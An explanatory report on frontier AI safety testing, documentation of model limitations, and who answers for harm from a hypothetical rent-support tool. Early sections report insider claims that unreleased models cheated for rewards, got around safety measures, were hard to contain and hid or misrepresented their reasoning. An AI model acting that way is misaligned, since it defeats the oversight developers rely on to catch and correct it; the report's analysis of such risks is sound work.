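Two weeks before the sycophancy release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says that testing time had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers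 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes one who called the change "reckless". All three articles repeat the same Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate one another.

When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. A policy can describe which tests a model must pass, but it doesn't show whether testers had enough time to do them well.

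Computers can run thousands of automated tests overnight, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean less testing, but people still need time to invent new attacks, investigate odd results and turn vague worries into tests. These accounts do not link the shortened safety tests to the sycophancy release, which went wrong partly because there was no test for sycophancy. Still, a few more days might have helped the uneasy testers explain their concerns.

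By 2026 some testers were also running out of sufficiently hard tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR (2026) had chosen a minimal set of tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

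### Staff who doubt that a model can be released

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

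The sources were concerned because models trained by trial and error get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. They also noted that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

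An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the summer's testing incidents, supports the point about internal models because unreleased models took part in it.

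Anonymous accounts like these can show that a debate exists and what it is about. Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee, and people may be franker when their employer can't identify them. But the accounts can't show how common the view is. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and Mills doesn't say how many sources worked at each company or had used the models themselves. At a company of 5,000 people, 25 sources would be 0.5% of the staff, and most of the others might agree or disagree with them. An anonymous survey of 200 randomly chosen employees could estimate the share who agree to within about seven percentage points, if nearly all of them replied.

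### Delaying the next model

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining a model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies have to slow down enough to manage the risks.

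Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said no incident had prompted the company's delay in training its next frontier model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic was willing to extend the delay. The company had also paused some model launches. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects such as alignment. Its existing products stayed available.

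Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to the reassigned researchers as a real loss. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they would be better able to judge.

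Delaying training makes sense if a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. A team that first checks whether its rent-support tool is safe at launch has usually exposed few people to it by then. But a company whose staff already use an unreleased model to build the next one has to make some of its safety decisions much earlier.

### Outside review of Anthropic's August report

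Anthropic publishes its own assessments of such risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, says that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The summary doesn't explain how the gap arose, but a team has to keep checking that its monitors and filters work, as well as the model.

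The report also covered AI speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. A company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than double.

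*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

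METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but says the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had since crossed it. In a stock market filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

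A difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the measurements are so uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9 by October, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that sets a threshold at 2 therefore also has to decide whether to act when it is confident it has reached 2, or as soon as it can no longer rule that out. Acting at the earlier point gives a more useful early warning but will produce more false alarms.

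METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. An earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, but removed nothing and did not change its conclusions.

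## Telling users and buyers what the system cannot do

Readers of Anthropic's public risk report saw a firmer conclusion than METR found in the private version. Buyers and users of ordinary software also depend on what the developer tells them, because they can't rerun its tests. They need to know which tasks the software does badly, which people it works badly for, and what to do about it. Developers can tell them in several ways, but their documents usually contain little about limits, and on-screen warnings may not change what people do.

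### Who sees each statement

| Statement | What it is | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short document published with a model | Developers choosing a model |
| System card | A long report on a model's abilities and safety tests | Specialists and some large buyers |
| Terms of use | The contract for using a product | Buyers' lawyers, and users who read contracts |
| On-screen warning | A fixed notice beside the output | Anyone using the screen |
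| Expressed uncertainty | A reply that includes words such as "I'm not sure" | The person who asked |
| Refusal | A reply that declines to answer | The person who asked |

The people a system affects may see none of these disclosures. A city official buying the rent-support tool might read its model card, and caseworkers would see any warning on their screens, but applicants would receive only a decision letter.

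System cards are long and mostly concern severe risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card for two new Anthropic models, which covers subjects including biological threats, cyberattacks and malicious influence campaigns. A council buying a benefits chatbot also needs to know how often the chatbot gets a deadline wrong, and only a test of the finished chatbot can show that.

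A model can express uncertainty or refuse to answer just when the user needs a warning, but this helps only if it does so on the questions it tends to get wrong. If a chatbot adds "I'm not sure" to right and wrong answers equally often, users can't tell from the phrase which answers to check.

### What the documents contain

Hugging Face encourages developers to publish a model card with sections on a model's uses, training, evaluation and limitations. The platform's own user study had found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses 32,000 of these cards. In the top 100, about 89% of the filled-in limitations sections contained disclaimers, which warn people against misuse rather than report what the model gets wrong.

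*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a smaller check of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, evaluation measures and computing needs, and about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for. The cards often mentioned limitations, bias and safety but rarely discussed them in depth. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of earlier research, reports that fewer than 30% of cards gave evaluation results. This may not conflict with the 90% figure, since the samples differ and a card can name a measure without giving a score.

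The largest developers also leave gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the companies behind general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the drop alone doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the index may have covered different companies or used stricter criteria. Companies tended to publish test results for abilities and risks but said little about their methods or about whether test questions had also appeared in the training data, so a buyer can't tell how far to trust a good score.

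Agents need fuller documentation, because a buyer must know what the agent is allowed to do without asking for approval as well as how often it is wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) therefore records autonomy and control separately from evaluation and safety for 30 widely used agents.

### Why developers write little about limits

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. Some left their models' limits out of the documentation for commercial reasons. One asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses", and another worked at a start-up that put efficiency first and planned to check later whether its models produced wrong output.

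Other developers did not know the limits themselves. An academic said that people who build models "don't really know where to start" when evaluating harmful output. His team had tried to provoke faults by hand but could not say how often the model hallucinated, so the team could only tell users in the documentation not to rely on the model. Another developer left hallucinations out of his tests because he rarely saw companies using benchmarks for them.

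Often nobody was clearly responsible for describing a system's limitations. One developer did not report bias that came from a public dataset, and thought somebody else might be checking for it. Another's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card so that people would know the team was not liable, though whether a disclaimer removes liability is a legal question. At one organisation an ethics team ran tests and helped write the section on bias and limitations, the only section the developers had not written. Even developers who made the effort could find it discouraging, because readers gave them little or no feedback.

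A survey suggests that time matters more than secrecy. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, asked 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face what keeps them from documenting their models fully:

| Obstacle | Always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 64% |
| Difficulty of capturing all the details | 39% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28% |
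| Competitive concerns | 13% |

Only 22% of respondents said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Few cited competitive concerns, but respondents may still fear losing sales, because the question was about information that might help rivals, not faults that might put off customers. More than half of the respondents were researchers, many of whom may have nothing to sell. It is also easier to say "no time" than "it would look bad". Only about 7% of the people invited took part.

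Leaving out information about a model can also lose users. Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 developers who reuse other people's models. When asked for their three main worries, 42% chose performance that falls short of the claims and 32% chose incomplete or unclear documentation. One said he avoided using a model in anything like a real product if critical information was missing and he couldn't find it elsewhere.

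Some of the time pressure comes from leaving documentation until the end. Practitioners forget details that they didn't record during development, according to *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, and reconstructing them later is slow and prone to error. Documentation can be more extensive when a dedicated team writes it for a required reader. In finance, people other than a model's developers often write about 100 pages on it for regulators, who have known criteria for assessing it, according to IBM's *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019).

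### Whether warnings change what people do

Someone who reads a warning may still ignore it. Some analysts who were shown such documents in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) found the safety and ethics information too abstract, and one said they "wouldn't worry too much about that". *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reviews research suggesting that warnings work only if people notice them, understand them and think they matter to the decision at hand. When a chatbot attaches the same notice to every answer, people learn to overlook it. Some users may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

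A specific warning can help users find many more mistakes with the same amount of checking. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and 8 of the wrong ones are among its 20 answers about deadlines. Users who respond to a general warning by checking 20 answers at random will find two mistakes on average, while users who follow a warning to check all 20 answers about deadlines will find eight.

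A team can test a warning before relying on it by planting known mistakes in a set of chatbot answers and showing the warning to only half of a group of users. The team then compares how many wrong answers each half accepts and how many right answers each half rejects. Asking users whether they trust the chatbot would not show whether the warning helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. They were also less common on topics where a mistake can do immediate harm. Across all the years and models, 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment had a disclaimer, compared with 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about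 drug safety and interactions.

The study measured what the models wrote, not what patients did, so it can't show how much protection patients lost. If people had learned to skip the notices, losing them changed little. But a person who asks about two drugs and gets a confident answer now has one less reason to call a pharmacist. If the notice returned to every answer, people would probably start skipping it again. Warnings would be more useful if they appeared on the kinds of questions where tests show the model makes dangerous mistakes, and if they named the person to ask instead.

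### Reading a hallucination rate

A number can mislead anyone who doesn't know what it counts, even if it looks more informative than a warning. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures do not mean that more than half of the models' answers are wrong.

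Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain how the company calculates the rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it fails to get right. Suppose a model with a rate of 59% gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Of the other 300, it answers 177 wrongly and declines or only partly answers 123. It therefore answers 17.7% of all the questions wrongly.

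Journalists can easily leave out this distinction. Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which a reader would take to mean 4.2% of all its answers. The figure also differs from the 11% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published two weeks earlier.

That October article has enough detail to work out what three leading models would do with 1,000 questions:

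| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 480 | 21 | 499 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 580 | 46 | 374 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 650 | about 175 | about 175 |

The counts for Claude Opus 5.5 come from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives 100 more right answers than Argon and 25 more wrong ones, so it is better than Argon unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Opus 5.5 gives about 170 more right answers than Argon but about 154 more wrong ones, so it is worse than Argon if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For someone appealing against a rent-support decision,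 a wrong deadline could mean losing a home, while a refusal might only mean a call to a caseworker. Someone looking for ideas to research further might prefer the model that answers more questions.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer nearly every question. In *All evaluations*, one version of Artificial Analysis' rankings, the lowest rate was 1%, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A buyer needs to see the share of right answers next to the hallucination rate.

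Neither number predicts how a finished product will perform. The test consists of questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, and the models cannot search for information and are instructed to decline if unsure. A benefits chatbot that looks up the council's rules and answers simpler questions may do much better, while one instructed always to be helpful may guess more. Artificial Analysis (2026) also revised its questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy or were public and correcting ambiguous ones, so older rates are not directly comparable with new ones.

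### Rewriting a vague warning

One of the model cards that Tang and colleagues examined warned that the model might make errors, including "producing incorrect information as if it were factual". This is true of every language model, and a reader can't do anything differently after reading it. A similar notice on the rent-support tool might tell caseworkers that "the system may make mistakes and may not work equally well for everyone." The tool's test results allow a more useful version, shown here with some invented details:

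> In tests, this tool was wrong for 3% of native speakers and 23% of other applicants. A caseworker must check every rejection before the letter goes out. We have not tested the tool on people in temporary housing or under the new income limit, so send those applications straight to a caseworker. Report suspected mistakes to the benefits team, which can switch the tool off.

The team could write the first sentence only because it separated its results by group. A team that hasn't done so can still write the third, because it knows what it hasn't tested. Developers who say they can't describe limits they have never measured can do the same.

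Applicants need a different statement, and it has to be in the decision letter:

> A computer program helped us decide your application, and it sometimes makes mistakes. You can ask for a person to check the decision for free. The number to call is below, and the deadline is 14 March. You can ask for an interpreter if you need one.

The letter leaves out the error rates because applicants need a way to get the decision checked more than they need a percentage. Many of the people the tool serves worst may struggle to read English, so the team should translate the letter and test it with a few of them. If they can't explain afterwards what to do and by what date, the letter needs rewriting.

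## Deciding who answers for harm

A clear decision letter helps a claimant challenge a wrong refusal, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the mistake or who should pay for the consequences. Some developers hold the person who acted on the software's advice responsible, while others name the customer, the company that supplied the model, their own managers or themselves.

Suppose a benefits office refuses rent support to a family that qualifies for it. A caseworker signed the refusal letter after a software tool advised refusal. The office bought the tool from a small company, which had built it on a language model rented from a large provider. The family wins its appeal, but only after losing its home.

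*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to answer for a harm like this. Recourse stops the harm, as when the office suspends the refusal while it checks the file again. Repair corrects the harm by paying the missing support. Reparation compensates the family for what nobody can restore, and prevention protects other families from the same harm. The office can suspend the refusal and pay the missing support on its own, but it can't fix a fault inside the tool. The party that owes the family compensation may therefore not be the one that has to change the software.

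### The caseworker

The best argument for holding the caseworker responsible is that the tool only gives advice. A caseworker can call the family and learn that a payslip came from a job that has ended, which no developer could have known. If the tool's makers had to answer for every decision, there would also be little reason to give caseworkers the authority to reject its advice.

Many developers in older studies held users mainly responsible for harm. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies in fields such as health care, vehicles and factory software. All six called ethics useful but said their development practices did not take it into account. Most had tried to limit harm, for example by cutting unpredictable features, but they left the main responsibility with the user. They also thought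 users had little need to know how the system worked, and one said this of the paper-mill workers who received his system's suggestions. These two views are hard to reconcile, because a person who knows nothing about how a tool reaches its advice has little basis for rejecting it.

These developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) reports the same view among eight people interviewed about three Finnish health-care prototypes. One prototype was a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation. A data analyst on the project accepted that it could misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to take useless action, "but no one is going to die because of it". By that standard, wrongly refusing someone a benefit barely counts as harm. The two studies cover only 14 interviews, all from 2019, so they can't show how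 common the attitude was then or is now.

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found a similar reliance on users among 17 people, mostly at start-ups and other small organisations. Five, including one in a city's analytics office, said that a biased model could still be safe to use because a person could overrule it or stop using it. Another of the five, at a medical diagnostics start-up, called the model's blind spots low risk because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60. Hopkins and Booth reply that the patient might not agree. A more cautious data scientist at a pet-care company worried that the model would undermine experts' judgement, and was working with designers to make its uncertainty obvious.

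The caseworker deserves much of the blame if the file plainly showed that the family qualified and the caseworker had time to read it. But an office that assigns 60 files in a seven-hour day allows seven minutes for each. Reviewers often miss a program's mistakes even under better conditions. If the office also praises staff for speed and questions them whenever they overrule the tool, it takes away most of the discretion that made the caseworker responsible.

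### The benefits office

Developers whose components have many uses tend to hold the customer responsible. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports how far 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects felt responsible for harm. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. He saw no way to stop that because "I didn't make the gun." Another had built a machine translation demo from existing parts. He knew that translations could be biased but thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side", with whoever put the service into use.

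For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, some of whom said the final decision was the client's. One said their firm advised clients and refused to do anything illegal, but "ultimately, it's up to the client."

This argument is strong in the rent-support case. The office knows the benefit rules and the people who apply, and it chose to let a model advise on refusals when it could have used the tool only to speed up approvals. The engineer's comparison is a weaker defence of the software company, which sold a tool for deciding benefits and knew how the office would use it. Widder and Nafus found that engineers felt they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. By the engineers' reasoning, the company bears more responsibility than the provider of the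 general-purpose model.

The office also needs enough information to choose well. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees said that accountability never came up with clients because "they don't understand what they don't understand." Another expected citizens to abandon companies they found untrustworthy. The risk of losing customers may restrain the maker of a shopping app, but the family can't take its application to a different benefits office.

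### The model's supplier

The software company depends on the provider's model, but only the provider can study how it was trained and correct it for every customer at once. An engineer who built virtual-reality software for defence clients described this kind of dependence to Widder and Nafus. His company distributed its products through Facebook's platform, which he did not trust, and he compared that to "putting our foundation on sand".

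Many researchers whose work contributes to such models accept some responsibility for later uses. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in language technology in May and June of that year. Among those who took a side, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and release a system that can easily be used in harmful ways. Women were more likely to agree than men (74% versus 53%). Only 41% thought governments should regulate the development and use of language technology.

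The survey predates ChatGPT, and 73% of the respondents were academics, who are not accountable to customers. It also concerned harmful uses, whereas nobody misused the rent-support tool. The provider's responsibility for the refusal depends on what went wrong. If the provider knew that the model misread documents in some languages and didn't disclose it, it shares the blame. If the software company never tested the model on benefits files, the provider can fairly say it couldn't have known that anyone was using the model to refuse rent support.

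### Management

Employees seldom choose their clients, deadlines or targets. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had no time at work for thinking about harm. He said "this is not part of the work", or at least not a part his superiors had told him to worry about. A private-sector practitioner in Orr and Davis's study said that data scientists were usually told, in effect, to maximise profit or clicks, and were given no moral guidance. A third practitioner said that an organisation's main concern was "am I going to break the law?", and that ethics was nice to think about but nebulous.

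If the software company's managers released the tool before anyone had tested it on applicants who weren't native speakers, they should answer for that decision. A junior developer could not have delayed the launch alone.

This excuse has limits, because managers rely on developers to tell them what might go wrong. Orr and Davis describe practitioners as experts working within other people's constraints. One interviewee said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it." Clients and executives can't check most technical choices, so developers make many of them alone. One admitted to limiting an improvement to what would fit into an afternoon. A developer who saw that the rent-support tool was much worse for some applicants and told nobody made a choice that management had no chance to reverse.

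### Dividing responsibility among them

Most of Orr and Davis's interviewees divided responsibility among several parties. They saw lawmakers, employers and clients as setting the terms and users as influencing what happened afterwards, and they accepted some responsibility themselves. Some also assigned a share to the machines, because learned systems can behave in ways nobody intended.

Sharing responsibility among people suits such products because they can fail through the interaction of their parts. In the rent-support case, a search step might have fetched last year's income limit, which the model then applied correctly. The company had prompted the model to give a recommendation without quoting the rule, so the caseworker had no easy way to spot the old figure. Each part could have passed its own tests. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies such interactions as one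 reason an organisation may not know the risks of a system it uses. Suppliers may also keep what they know confidential or not realise they have created a risk.

Many engineers think about responsibility one component at a time. Dividing a program into modules, so that each team can work without knowing the details of the others' code, is ordinary good practice. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers also learn from it to treat harm outside their module as somebody else's job. Hopkins and colleagues add that AI supply chains lack the clean separation between parts that would make a failure easy to find and isolate. If both are right, engineers are dividing responsibility by module even though failures can be hard to trace to a single module.

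The obvious danger is that shared responsibility becomes nobody's. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists responsibility spread across teams and companies among the conditions that make it impossible to hold anyone to account. The remedy in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* is to divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while the regulated organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. Applied to the refusal, that might look like this:

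| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The facts in this family's file | Overruled the advice |
| Benefits office | How often claimants won appeals | Allowed more time, or stopped using the tool for refusals |
| Software company | Error rates for different applicants, and the age of its rules | Updated the rules and shown them to the caseworker |
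| Model provider | The model's general weaknesses | Corrected them or warned customers |

This works better for the family than any of the single answers, because the family can complain to the office without first finding out which component failed. The office can then try to recover the cost from its suppliers, but whether it succeeds depends on its contracts. A small city has little power to make a large provider accept liability, so the office may end up paying for mistakes that only the provider could have prevented.

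### What newer research adds

The interviews described so far took place before most teams built products on rented language models. Renting strengthens the case for holding suppliers responsible, because a provider can change or retire a model that its customers can't inspect. But customers still make decisions about prompts, documents and safeguards that the supplier never sees.

Newer work on this problem contains more analysis than evidence from developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control, but its evidence is Widder and Nafus's interviews. *No One to Blame* cites the same interviews, so the three works aren't three independent findings. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, only one of them a woman, and their sample can't show how many developers hold each view.

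The attitude seems to have persisted. Two of the developers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed about documentation had left bias for someone else to check or relied on a standard disclaimer. But two remarks are weak evidence, and a team with paying customers in a regulated field might answer quite differently.

### Whom the public blames

Members of the public tend to blame both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 people. In one, an AI system rejected a job applicant. In another, it classed a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as a non-critical patient. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its "user" deserved, and how far each had been responsible for making sure that the decision was correct. These are the average ratings of that responsibility,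 on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Who | Hiring | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2.66 | 3.26 |
| Developer | 4.10 | 4.40 |
| Organisation using the system | 4.03 | 4.71 |

The researchers also varied the stated reason for the system's decision and, in the medical case, whether the woman died. Blame for the developer rose most when the stated reason for deciding against her was that she was a woman, and blame for the hospital rose most when she died. People blamed each party about as much when there was an ordinary explanation as when there was none. If people judge benefits decisions the same way, the family's loss of its home would mainly increase blame for the office, while a discriminatory reason for the refusal would mainly increase blame for the software company.

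The results don't directly contradict the developers who leave responsibility with users, because the "user" in the experiments was the hiring company or the hospital, while the Finnish developers often meant a doctor or a factory worker. The experiments didn't cover how much blame a caseworker deserves for following bad advice.

Expecting someone to deal with a risk is also different from blaming them after something has gone wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 people in the United States who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Respondents answered in their own words and could name several groups:

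| Who should address the harms | Share who named them |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

Some respondents said the companies were best placed to act because "They built it", and wanted government to make them do so. The low figure for end users contrasts sharply with the Finnish interviews. But respondents who left users out of a written answer weren't necessarily excusing them, and 93% of respondents used generative AI themselves, so for many, naming users would have meant assigning the work to people like themselves. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier American survey in which people gave individuals more responsibility for governing AI than corporations. The wording and the sample clearly affect the results, and a company can't treat either survey as a settled public verdict.

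### What courts and lawmakers have decided

The clearest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024. It concerned a man who booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested, in the tribunal's reading, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision supports the idea that an organisation can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software, but it doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not examine whether a supplier should share the cost.

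The lawsuits over deaths have targeted companies further up the supply chain, with less conclusive results. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue, including claims against Google. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death, and no jury did either, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

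In another case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. This defence is a legal version of the developers' argument about users. It is least convincing when the user is a child in crisis, because that child can hardly be the main safeguard against the product's failures.

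California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, but no court has ruled on that claim yet. OpenAI built the models and was running them itself, so it can't argue that a customer chose a dangerous use.

European law is about to make it easier to sue software companies for some kinds of harm. The new Product Liability Directive is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person may be able to sue the supplier of a model.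 Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Free software that people develop outside a business is exempt.

The directive would probably do little for the family refused rent support. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or lost income alone. The family might have a claim if losing its home had caused a diagnosed illness, but for the money itself it would have to rely on its appeal or on other national laws. European product law defines harm more broadly than the Finnish developers did, but with similar limits. The European Commission also proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

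### Whether liability changes developers' views

None of these studies shows that it does. The existing evidence is what people said about rules already in force. To find out, researchers would have to question developers before and after a change in the law, or compare similar developers under different laws.

Some interview research suggests that law gets developers' attention. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees said that regulation lets a chief executive act on a moral concern without having to defend it to shareholders. Law can therefore change what a company does even if nobody's opinion changes.

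Vakkuri and colleagues concluded from the five-company Finnish study that regulation forces developers to consider ethics and makes them more aware of it. But the health-care developer they quote in support said that strict rules had made the developer's team think about ethics "even less", because the rules had already settled the matter. Fear of liability can also make evidence harder to find, as it did when the SMIRK team removed most contributors' details from its safety argument.

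Researchers could use the new directive to test this properly. They could survey companies that sell software in the European Union, both now and in two years, alongside similar companies that don't sell there. Asking who should answer for a wrongly refused benefit as well as for a physical injury would show whether developers come to take a wider view of harm or only pay more attention to the kinds they can be sued for.

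## Getting concerns acted on inside a company

Suppose a developer of the rent-support tool finds, a week before launch, that it is wrong for 23% of applicants who aren't native speakers. The developer can't fix this alone, because retraining the model on more examples or leaving every rejection to a caseworker would take time and money that other people control.

### Where a concern can stall

The concern can stall before it reaches a manager, because looking for such problems may be nobody's job. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on the fairness or accountability of AI products, but 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official duties. Some volunteers couldn't work out how to present the work in their performance reviews. One interviewee said that raising a new issue led straight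 to the question "Whose job is this?"

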